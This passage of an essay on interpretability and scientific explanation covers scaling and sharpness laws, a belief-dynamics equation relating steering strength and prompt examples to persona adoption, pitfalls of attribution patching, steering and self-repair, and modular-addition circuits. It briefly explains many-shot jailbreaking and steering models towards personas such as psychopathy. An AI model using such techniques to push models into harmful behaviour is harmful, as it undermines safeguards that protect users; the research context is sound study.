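The mechanists seem to be right about any single system. The two invented circuits differ in what the inhibitory cell receives, but in both, raising the neighbour's drive lowers the cell's response. That is a causal fact about each circuit, and we can state it without mentioning a transmitter. The mechanists' reply doesn't explain why the formula is so widespread, which depends on the circuits' history rather than their present wiring.

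Recent research complicates both factual claims. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that normalisation in a monkey's primary visual cortex differs between cell layers in its spatial scale, its timing and the stimuli that trigger it. So "the same computation" may in fact be several different computations, even within one area. A formula with an adjustable gain, constant and exponent can also fit many curves that rise and level off. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* accepts that various mechanisms can implement normalisation but cites evidence for one, recurrent amplification, in which cells excite one another in a way that boosts weak inputs more than strong ones. If that proved to be the usual mechanism in the cortex, a common circuit would explain part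 of the pattern.

Chirimuuta's later book, *The Brain Abstracted*, is about how neuroscientists simplify. According to Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, the book stresses the danger of taking the results of simplification literally. That caution applies equally to a formula that fits many brain areas and to a diagram of one area.

### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious forecast of general laws for artificial networks in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics, is already taking shape. They say it should aspire to be the physics of deep learning, as mechanistic interpretability aims to be its biology. They are optimistic partly because researchers know the equations that update the weights and can record every weight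 and activation. Hodgkin and Huxley, by contrast, had to infer what was happening in the membrane.

The theory is mostly about training and about coarse statistics, which average over many weights or inputs. Its best-known laws are the neural scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the loss on new data (a measure of error) falls as a power of the amount of computing, data or parameters. If the exponent were 0.05, ten times as much computing would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. These laws are useful for planning, but Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They compare such laws to those of Kepler, Boyle and Snell, which scientists discovered before they could explain them. Craver used Snell's law to argue that a law can be correct and still not explain, and the two sides agree on this.

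Another of their examples does come with an explanation. The sharpness of a network's loss is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in the direction where it changes fastest. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, and then stays close to that value. We can see why from a single weight w with loss ½sw², where s is the sharpness. The slope is sw, so one training step changes w to w − ηsw, or (1 − ηs)w. If η is 0.1, then 2/η is 20. At a sharpness of 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so the weight swings from side to side and settles. At 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1 and the swings grow. In a real network, growing swings push the weights back towards regions where the loss is less sharp.

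This explains a regularity in networks of several architectures without referring to a circuit. It resembles a mechanistic explanation, with weights as the parts and training steps as the activities, but it explains how the network changes, not how the trained network computes an answer.

Neural collapse, which Simon and colleagues also discuss, is a law about activations. Late in the training of an image classifier, the last hidden layer's activations for all images of one class gather tightly around their average. The class averages end up equally far apart, at the corners of a triangle if there are three classes and of a regular tetrahedron if there are four. Later theoretical work showed that this arrangement minimises a standard loss combined with a small penalty on large weights. This general argument explains why the activations have this quantitative relation, even in networks whose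 earlier layers may do quite different things.

But the corners are interchangeable. Swapping the averages for cats and trucks leaves the geometry unchanged, so one can't tell from the law which activations stand for cats, still less how the network recognises one. That kind of meaning has to come from somewhere else, such as the labels in the data or an interpretability researcher's experiments. Simon and colleagues say their theory should give up detail in exchange for insight, be explicit about what it can't describe, and work alongside interpretability. None of the laws they list would explain why the "afraid" activation in Claude rises with the dose of Tylenol.

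The argument that details are irrelevant also has a gap. Theorists often study networks with infinitely many units per layer, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to a real container of gas. Simon and colleagues note a widespread belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to these infinite ones. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They say a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way would refute it.

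### A law for steering and examples

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest thing to a general law about particular activations. It relates a language model's behaviour to the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of steering, both of which an experimenter can control. The model can pick up a pattern from the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Steering means pushing activations along a chosen direction.

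Bigelow and colleagues start from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Suppose a model may or may not answer questions as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist. The odds are the probability that it adopts the persona divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing some evidence equal the prior log odds plus a term for the evidence. If every example in the prompt fits the persona, an ideal reasoner would add the same amount for each one. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less from later examples, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence term grow as N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α sets how quickly the gains shrink.

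For steering, they assume that the persona corresponds to a direction and that the log odds depend linearly on the activation along it. Pushing the activations m times that direction then adds an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt. Putting the two together gives

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where b stands for the prior odds and a and γ for how strongly steering and examples count (this γ has nothing to do with the gain in normalisation). The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), an S-shaped function of the log odds. The model is as likely as not to give such an answer when the log odds are zero, which happens at

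N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

examples. With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering is at 6² = 36 examples. Steering at m = 1 brings it down to 4² = 16, and steering the other way, at m = −1, puts it off until 8² = 64.

| Examples (N) | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
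| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The probabilities in the table change slowly at first and then quickly. At 36 examples, raising m from −1 to 1 takes the model from rarely giving the persona's answer to nearly always giving it. Bigelow and colleagues point out that this pattern matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies it.

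The researchers tested the equation on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model answered yes or no when asked whether it would say such a thing. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples. To find a steering direction, they subtracted the model's average activations on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set. They applied the direction at the single layer where it worked best, layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

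For each persona and model, they averaged the probabilities over 100 random prompts for every combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They fitted the four constants to these 725 averages. To check the fit, they repeatedly set aside the results for a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted those results.

| Model | Correlation with held-out behaviour | Correlation with crossover points |
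|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The equation fitted the much larger Llama-3.1-70B equally well, with a correlation of 0.98, even though that model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was 0.96 on a task in which a model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

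In Llama-3.1-8B, the equation held only at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards 50–50, even after many examples. In some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

### Whether the equation explains the answers

The equation counts as an explanation by Woodward's test because an experimenter can set both the steering strength and the number of examples, and the equation gives roughly the right answer for many values of each. With the invented constants, it explains why a model steered at m = 1 adopts the persona after 36 examples, since without steering the model would not yet have adopted it. The equation fails under strong steering, which limits the range of the explanation, as the ReLU did for B = 3A, but it still explains the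 model's behavior within that range.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The S-shape is largely built in, because a language model turns its scores for "yes" and "no" into probabilities with the same S-shaped function. The held-out strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit, so the check was closer to filling gaps in a curve than to predicting something new. A correlation can also be high even when the predictions are all too large. The substantial claim is that the effects of steering and examples add, so steering at m = 1 should shift the log odds by the same amount after 4 examples as after 64. Steering could easily have had a larger effect after more examples, for instance, but the close match across whole grids of results is good evidence that the two effects do add.

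It is much weaker evidence for describing the model as having beliefs. The right-hand side of the equation is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is what a single unit in a network computes before its nonlinearity. Bigelow and colleagues call b a prior, but they estimated it from the same behaviour it is supposed to account for, and it could equally be any baseline tendency to say yes or no in character. They leave open how a model carries out the updating, where in the network the evidence from the examples builds up, and what algorithm combines it. A mechanist would call the answers to those questions the explanation. The equation also describes averages over 100 prompts, so it can't explain why the model gave a particular answer to one of them.

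Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, agrees with the mechanists that predicting well, supporting claims about what would have happened, and unifying different cases are not enough to make a model of this type explanatory. But Gervais argues that such a model can also provide understanding, which is necessary for explanation and at the least makes the model more than a description. The belief-dynamics equation fits this view, since anyone who understands it can see without calculating that a push towards a persona will have the same effect as some number of examples, and that two harmless-looking changes can together move a model past the crossover.

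The equation is also weak as a general law because, although its form is the same in every model, its constants are fitted separately for each model and persona. The models are all transformers trained to predict text, which may be why they agree. Batterman and Rice would want an argument that differences in wiring can't matter. The derivation from Bayes' rule is a start, but it assumes that the model has a direction for the persona and reads its belief off that direction linearly.

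An intervention could test part of that assumption by holding the activation along the persona's direction fixed and then adding examples to the prompt. If examples and steering both work through that activation, the extra examples should no longer change the answer. They should still change it if they affect it by another path, and the equation is the same in both cases.

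## What a plotted dependence shows about causes inside a model

Holding a persona's activation fixed while adding examples is one of several ways to measure how quantities in a model depend on each other. Researchers can also let ordinary text vary the activations, write inputs that change one property in steps, calculate a slope at a single point, move an activation gradually from one value to another, or push it steadily further in one direction. Any of these methods can give a straight line, but what the line shows about causes depends on what the researchers varied. The table gives each method's result for the three wirings of the toy network, starting from x = 2 where the method needs a starting point.

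| Method | What varies | What one records | x → A → B | x → A → M → B | x → A, x → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter plot | Inputs, as they occur | A and B | B = 3A | B = 3A | B = 3A |
| Tuning curve | x, in chosen steps | A and B | B = 3A | B = 3A | B = 3A |
| Local gradient | Nothing | Slope of B against A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interpolation | A, from 2 to 0 | B | Falls steadily from 6 to 0 | Falls steadily from 6 to 0 | Stays at 6 |
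| Steering | A, from −2 to 4 | B | Rises steadily from −6 to 12 | Stays at 0 until A = 0, then rises to 12 | Stays at 6 |

Scatter plots and tuning curves can't distinguish any of the wirings from one another. Gradients and interpolation identify the network in which A has no effect on B. Steering A below zero also distinguishes the other two from each other, but only because M contains a ReLU. Without the ReLU, an experimenter could tell them apart only by holding M fixed.

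Researchers can do something similar in real models by freezing part of the computation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes replacing all of a model's activations at one point with those from another input. With the attention weights frozen, 90% of the effect on the output remained, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in those weights.

### Natural and synthetic inputs

A scatter plot can mislead even about a single neuron. Many recent language models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the same incoming activations, g and u. The neuron's activation is

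Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

Inputs with opposite signs can produce nearly the same activation. It is 0.80 when g is 1 and u is 1.1, and 0.81 when g is −1 and u is −3. Raising u by 1 raises the activation by 0.73 when g is 1, but lowers it by 0.27 when g is −1. A plot of the activation against u over ordinary text would therefore mix lines that slope in opposite directions.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded how often each combination of signs of g and u occurred in each neuron. One neuron in the last layer has output weights that correspond closely to the word "again". Its g was positive and its u negative 67.7% of the time, which made the activation negative, although they had expected the signs usually to match because the weights that compute g and u are similar. The connection with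 "again" became clear only when both were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The largest of those activations often came just before "again" or where it would have been a plausible next word, as after "once". They found no obvious pattern when both were positive, yet such cases would have made up most of a list of the neuron's strongest positive activations, because Swish(g) never falls below about −0.28.

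Synthetic inputs let researchers control what changes. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) used sentences about awaited events, each in ten versions that differed only in when the event would happen, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". In seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a probe at every layer to tell short time spans from long ones. They then measured the average activation along the probe's direction for each version. This average rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, so going from one year to ten added about as much as going from one day to ten. Averaged over layers, this relation accounted for 90.5% to 95.4% of the variation, depending on the model.

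These results show that the wording of a sentence affects the activation. They are weaker evidence that the activation measures duration, because the ten time spans are spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the number of days against each version's place in the list, from 1 to 10, accounts for 99% of the variation. The activation could therefore depend only on the order of the time spans and give nearly the same plot. Gupta and Shenk did compare the logarithmic curve with one based on rank, but the two are hard to distinguish with these ten points.

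The curve also doesn't show whether the model uses the activation. Pythia-12B's fit was the poorest of the seven models but still close, at 90.5%. Yet when Gupta and Shenk asked it to label sentences with explicit time phrases as short-term or long-term, it was right only 62.7% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They also report that the attention heads (parallel parts of an attention module) that represent the time span most strongly are almost entirely different from the heads that causally control it. A neat tuning curve in one of the heads that represent the time span would be much like the plot of B against A when no path leads from A to B.

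### Detecting a concept and changing it

A direction can be very good for detecting a concept but poor for changing it. Suppose one unit's activation is a signal for the concept plus noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves the signal, so the best probe gives the units weights of 1 and −1, even though the concept has no effect on the second unit. If the model's answer depends only on the first unit, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction moves that unit by only 0.71, because it also moves the second unit. A push of the same length along the first unit alone moves it by 1.

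Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each concept, they tried a series of directions, ranging from one that corrects for background variation, as the probe in the example does, to the mean difference in activations between texts with and without the concept. A stronger push has larger effects overall, so they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

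The best probes were nearer the correcting end. For truthfulness, steering with them changed the models' preference for true answers over false ones only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, they steered about as well as the mean difference, though directions between the two steered better than either. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

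Even the mean difference doesn't predict how well steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured, for 50 behaviours, how far apart a model's average activations were on positive and negative examples, and how strongly the model showed the behaviour when steered. It found no meaningful relation between the two, so the size of a difference in activations is a poor guide to its causal importance.

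### Slopes at a single point

Patching in values from another input one part at a time is slow in a large model, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. They calculate the slope of the output with respect to each activation, then multiply it by the change patching would make to that activation. A few passes through the network give estimates for all the parts.

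The estimates rely on the slope staying the same over the whole change. In the earlier example, where B is 3 times the smaller of A and 2, the slope is zero when A is 3. The estimated effect of patching A to 0 is therefore zero, but B falls from 6 to 0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure and a remedy, averaging the slope along a path from one input to the other. As A moves from 3 to 0, the slope is 0 for a third of the way and 3 for the rest, so the average is 2. Multiplying by the change in A, −3, gives the correct effect, −6.

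Attention also has flat regions. The weight that one position in the text gives to another depends on a score, and *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a small weight α becomes large only once the score has risen by about log(1/α). For example, a weight of 0.01 reaches 0.50 when the score rises by about 4.6. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point would give a weight of less than 0.06.

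Gradient estimates of a patch's effect can be seriously wrong in practice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared these estimates with real patching in models that control robots. In the model π0.5, the correlation between them was 0.089, too small to distinguish from zero. For one type of altered instruction, gradients predicted the largest positive effect, but patching gave a negative one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) argues that the error should be largest where the slope changes most between the original and patched activations. It therefore predicts large errors in Pythia-410M and small ones in GPT-2 on a task that requires identifying who receives something in a sentence.

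One suspected source of the errors was LayerNorm, the step that rescales a model's activations. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm and found that the gradient estimates were no more accurate.

### Activation plateaus

Moving an activation in steps shows where the slope of the output's response changes. Stefan, a researcher at Apollo Research, took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated them by increasing angles in random directions. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. When the rotation started from random points with the same average and spread as real activations, the output changed from the beginning.

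Stefan's explanation is that the network suppresses noise. A real activation contains a limited number of active features, and a random push adds a little to many others, which the network can suppress until they become large. Stefan also warned that GPT-2 may behave strangely on activations that no text produces. Pushes towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than random pushes, which at first supported the explanation. Stefan later became less confident in it, because differences between the baselines may account for much of the effect.

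Plateaus build up gradually through the network. When an early activation in GPT-2 Large is moved step by step from its value on one sentence to its value on another that differs only in the last word, each later layer makes the resulting curve flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle. Freezing the outputs of the MLP blocks removes the plateaus, but freezing the attention modules has little effect.

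This can happen without a sharp switch in any layer. For example, let t be the position between the two sentences, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer changes t to t²/(t² + (1 − t)²).

| Starting position | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

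The slope at the midpoint is 2 after one layer, 4 after two and 8 after three, because the slopes of successive layers multiply. No single part acts as a switch, though someone who saw only the final curve might look for one. Because the curve has a plateau, the gradient at a real activation can be close to zero even when a larger change in the same direction would matter a great deal.

### Steering at increasing strength

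Interpolation stops at a value that some real input produced, but steering can go much further. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give the most thorough account of what happens as steering gets stronger. They derived predictions from a simplified model and tested them on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. At each strength, they sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present in each response.

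The share of responses containing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. But most individual words related to the concept became more likely as the strength increased and then less likely again, and only a few kept becoming more likely.

Both patterns can occur even if steering has a linear effect on each word's score. Suppose a model's next word can be "the", "happy" or "ecstatic", with scores of 0, −1 + α and −4 + 2α respectively, where α is the steering strength. The probability of each word is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all three words.

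| Strength (α) | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

"Happy" becomes less likely after its peak because the score for "ecstatic" rises faster. So the effect of steering can be linear in the scores but far from linear in the probabilities. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' finding that log odds change linearly at moderate steering strengths.

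Harm to the model's general performance follows a different curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this harm by cross-entropy, the average penalty for predicting the next word badly. At small steering strengths, the added penalty grows with the square of the strength, so if a strength of 1 adds 0.01, a strength of 2 adds 0.04. The slope at zero strength is therefore zero, and someone who looked only at that slope could conclude that steering does no harm. At very high strengths, the added direction outweighs the rest of the activation, and the output stops depending on the prompt. Effects measured in that range are weak evidence of how the model normally uses the direction.

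Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, shows that comparing steering effects at a single strength can be misleading. Pinto steered models in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where they used tools over several turns. Earlier work had compared the settings by dividing steering's effect on the agent by its effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108. The fitted curves levelled off at nearly the same height in both settings but reached the halfway point at different strengths. Gemma-3-12B, for example, reached it in the agent setting at 62% of the strength needed in chat.

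These results also make it harder to tell why steering fails in a given case. The strength may have been wrong for that setting, or the model may not represent the concept as a fixed direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the limits of steering as a way to find where a model lacks such a direction.

Full curves need checking as well. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to −0.005 at 43, after its outputs had stopped making sense. The fitted curve put the halfway point beyond the collapse, making the agent appear to need much more steering than the chat model. The measured response first reached half at a strength that suggested the opposite, and Pinto excluded the case.

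### When later parts compensate

The rest of the network may respond to an intervention in ways that hide its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this by comparing two measures of an attention head's contribution. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to the logit, or score, of the correct next token. The total effect, as *Successor Heads* (2023) defines it, also includes what the head does through later parts of the network. Rushing and Nanda measured the total effect by replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text, a form of ablation. If a head adds 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair.

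One study ablated each head in Pythia-1B in turn, on a million tokens of the model's training text, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of the repair needs no backup part at all. Ablating a head often makes the activations smaller overall, so LayerNorm divides them by a smaller factor, S′ instead of S, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing else after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

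change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

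Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That figure is far too low as a measure of what the head itself usually writes, but it correctly measures what the model would lose without the head. They point out that this makes it unclear what a component's "true effect" is.

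This is a bigger problem for measured slopes than for circuit diagrams. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that understates their effects will often still identify them. Borderline components are harder to classify, because some may have more of their effect repaired than others. Rushing and Nanda suggest reducing the distortion by freezing the scaling factor or using path patching, in which a researcher changes a component's output only along chosen paths.

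### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues use self-repair, among other examples, to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its role is the operation it performs. They also describe a similar case from neuroscience, in which briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to that region. Silencing the region briefly also disturbs circuits further along, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a component performs, then choose interventions that would have different results under rival accounts.

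A full response curve can help distinguish between explanations of how one activation affects another. Suppose activation A is 2, activation C is 3, and activation B is 6. A might add to B, so that B = 3A, or multiply C, so that B = A × C, or act as a switch that sets B to 6 whenever A is at least 1.

| Proposed role | A = 0, C = 3 | A = 1, C = 3 | A = 2, C = 3 | A = 3, C = 3 | A = 2, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
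| Adds | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Multiplies | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Switches | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ablating A gives 0 under every proposal, so it shows only that A is relevant. Measuring B at several values of A shows whether the switch proposal is correct. But adding and multiplying give the same curve as long as C stays at 3, so the researcher has to repeat the measurements at another value of C to tell them apart. This ambiguity matters in practice because gated neurons multiply two quantities by design. A response curve therefore shows more about a component's role than a single ablation does, and curves measured under different conditions show still more.

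Even a set of curves may not show what an activation stands for. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes steering models with directions associated with particular tasks. In Llama, the direction for the right task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect did not depend on length alone. The researchers then kept the task but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. Part of it remained tied to the same literal label, which counts against reading the direction as a signal for the correct answer. If the researchers had used only the original labels, the response curve would have fitted both a signal for the correct answer and a signal for a particular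 label, however many steering strengths they tried.

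## A test case: networks that learn modular addition

Competing explanations of an activation are easier to tell apart when a task has exact answers and researchers can try every input. In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder after dividing a + b by p. People add hours this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With p = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1 and 1 + 4 gives 5.

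Small networks that learn this task are among the best understood neural networks. They have very few layers, and with p = 113 there are only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. The mathematics of remainders is also thoroughly worked out, which makes it easier to recognise the method a network has learned. Many researchers began studying the task because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, fairly suddenly starts getting new ones right.

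### A sum of cosines

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the input pairs. It soon got all of those right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it got the rest right.

Inside the trained network, activations rise and fall in waves as a or b increases. Nanda and colleagues interpreted these waves as coordinates on a circle. For a frequency k, the network places the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so the coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

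cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, each possible answer c gets a score, which is a sum over frequencies of terms of the form

α cos(w(a + b − c))

where α is the strength of that frequency. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest possible score from every frequency. With p = 7 and frequency 1, for instance, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.62. Adding frequencies 2 and 3 at the same strength raises the right answer to 3 and puts every wrong answer at −0.5, because an answer that does well on one frequency does badly on another.

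The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a strength fitted to each frequency, the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the 1.4 million scores (one for every combination of a, b and c). Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation to test whether the network depended on these waves.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
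| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP units with fitted wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| In those formulas, keep only the waves in a + b | 0.00000006 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

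Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Although ablation can mislead, the removals and the replacements here support the same conclusion.

Several of the replacements improved the network, so the formula isn't an exact description of it. The formula describes the part of the computation that produces the correct answers, and the rest seems to be mostly noise. As Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues also did not explain how the MLP turns its input waves into its output waves, though they identified both correctly.

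### The clock and the pizza

Other networks reach the same answers with a measurably different relation between activations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. The other had constant attention, which could add information from a and b but not multiply it. Both kinds placed numbers on circles and got every answer right.

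Zhong and colleagues call the method with multiplied coordinates the Clock. They found that the constant-attention network takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and they named this method the Pizza. The midpoint lies in a direction halfway between the two angles, or directly opposite. Doubling its direction gives the angle of the sum either way, because a half-turn becomes a full turn. But the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the score becomes

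|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With p = 7 and frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart.

| | 3 + 5 | 1 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two points | 154.3° and 257.1° | 51.4° and 205.7° |
| Direction of the midpoint | 205.7° | 128.6° |
| Direction after doubling | 51.4°, the position of 1 | 257.1°, the position of 5 |
| Score of the right answer, Clock | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the right answer, Pizza | 0.62 | 0.22 |
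| Lead over the best wrong answer, Clock | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Lead over the best wrong answer, Pizza | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Both methods give the right answer to both sums, but the Pizza's margin on 1 + 4 is so small that a little noise could make its answer wrong. The problem is worst when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine.

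ReLU units can double an angle without multiplying anything. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Both are 1 at 0° and 0 at 45°, though at 30° the first is 0.37 and the second 0.5. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated arrangements in trained networks.

To test the formula, they kept only one of the network's circles and compared the network's scores with each formula's predictions. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, this network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the extra factor predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the ordinary-attention network got every sum right.

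They isolated the circles because combining frequencies can hide the factor. With p = 7, the factors for 3 + 5 at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90. For 1 + 4 they are 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62, the same numbers in another order. A Pizza network that used all three frequencies at equal strength would give the right answer a score of 1.75 for every pair of different numbers, so a plot of that score against a − b would be flat except where a = b.

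Zhong and colleagues also compared the slopes of the network's scores with respect to a's and b's coordinates. If a score depends only on x + y, its slopes with respect to x and y are always equal, but if it depends on x × y, those slopes are y and x, which usually differ. The slopes were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the other. This is good evidence that the constant-attention network doesn't multiply the coordinates of a and b.

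As they gradually adjusted attention from constant to ordinary, networks changed from Pizza to Clock on these measures, and some appeared to mix the two. But the two formulas may not cover every network, since only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings circular enough to meet the paper's threshold.

### How the hidden units double an angle

Yip and colleagues explained what the MLP does in constant-attention networks. Nearly all of a unit's input comes from one frequency, and the unit has an input phase φ, which shifts its wave along. Its output weights form a wave too, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the factor for a − b, a unit contributes

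ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score of c. Adding up such contributions over all phases from −π to π gives ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the formula for the score. A real network has a limited number of units, so it approximates this total much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues checked the pattern in another 150 transformers. They could also put a limit on the MLP's error from its weights alone, without running every input.

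The doubled phase is easy to miss in a diagram. Suppose a network with p = 7 and frequency 1 has five hidden units, with phases of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Each unit averages cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ) and applies ReLU to the result. For 3 + 5, the activations are 0, 0.08, 0.61, 0.30 and 0. The table gives the scores when the output phase is 2φ and when it is φ.

| Answer (c) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
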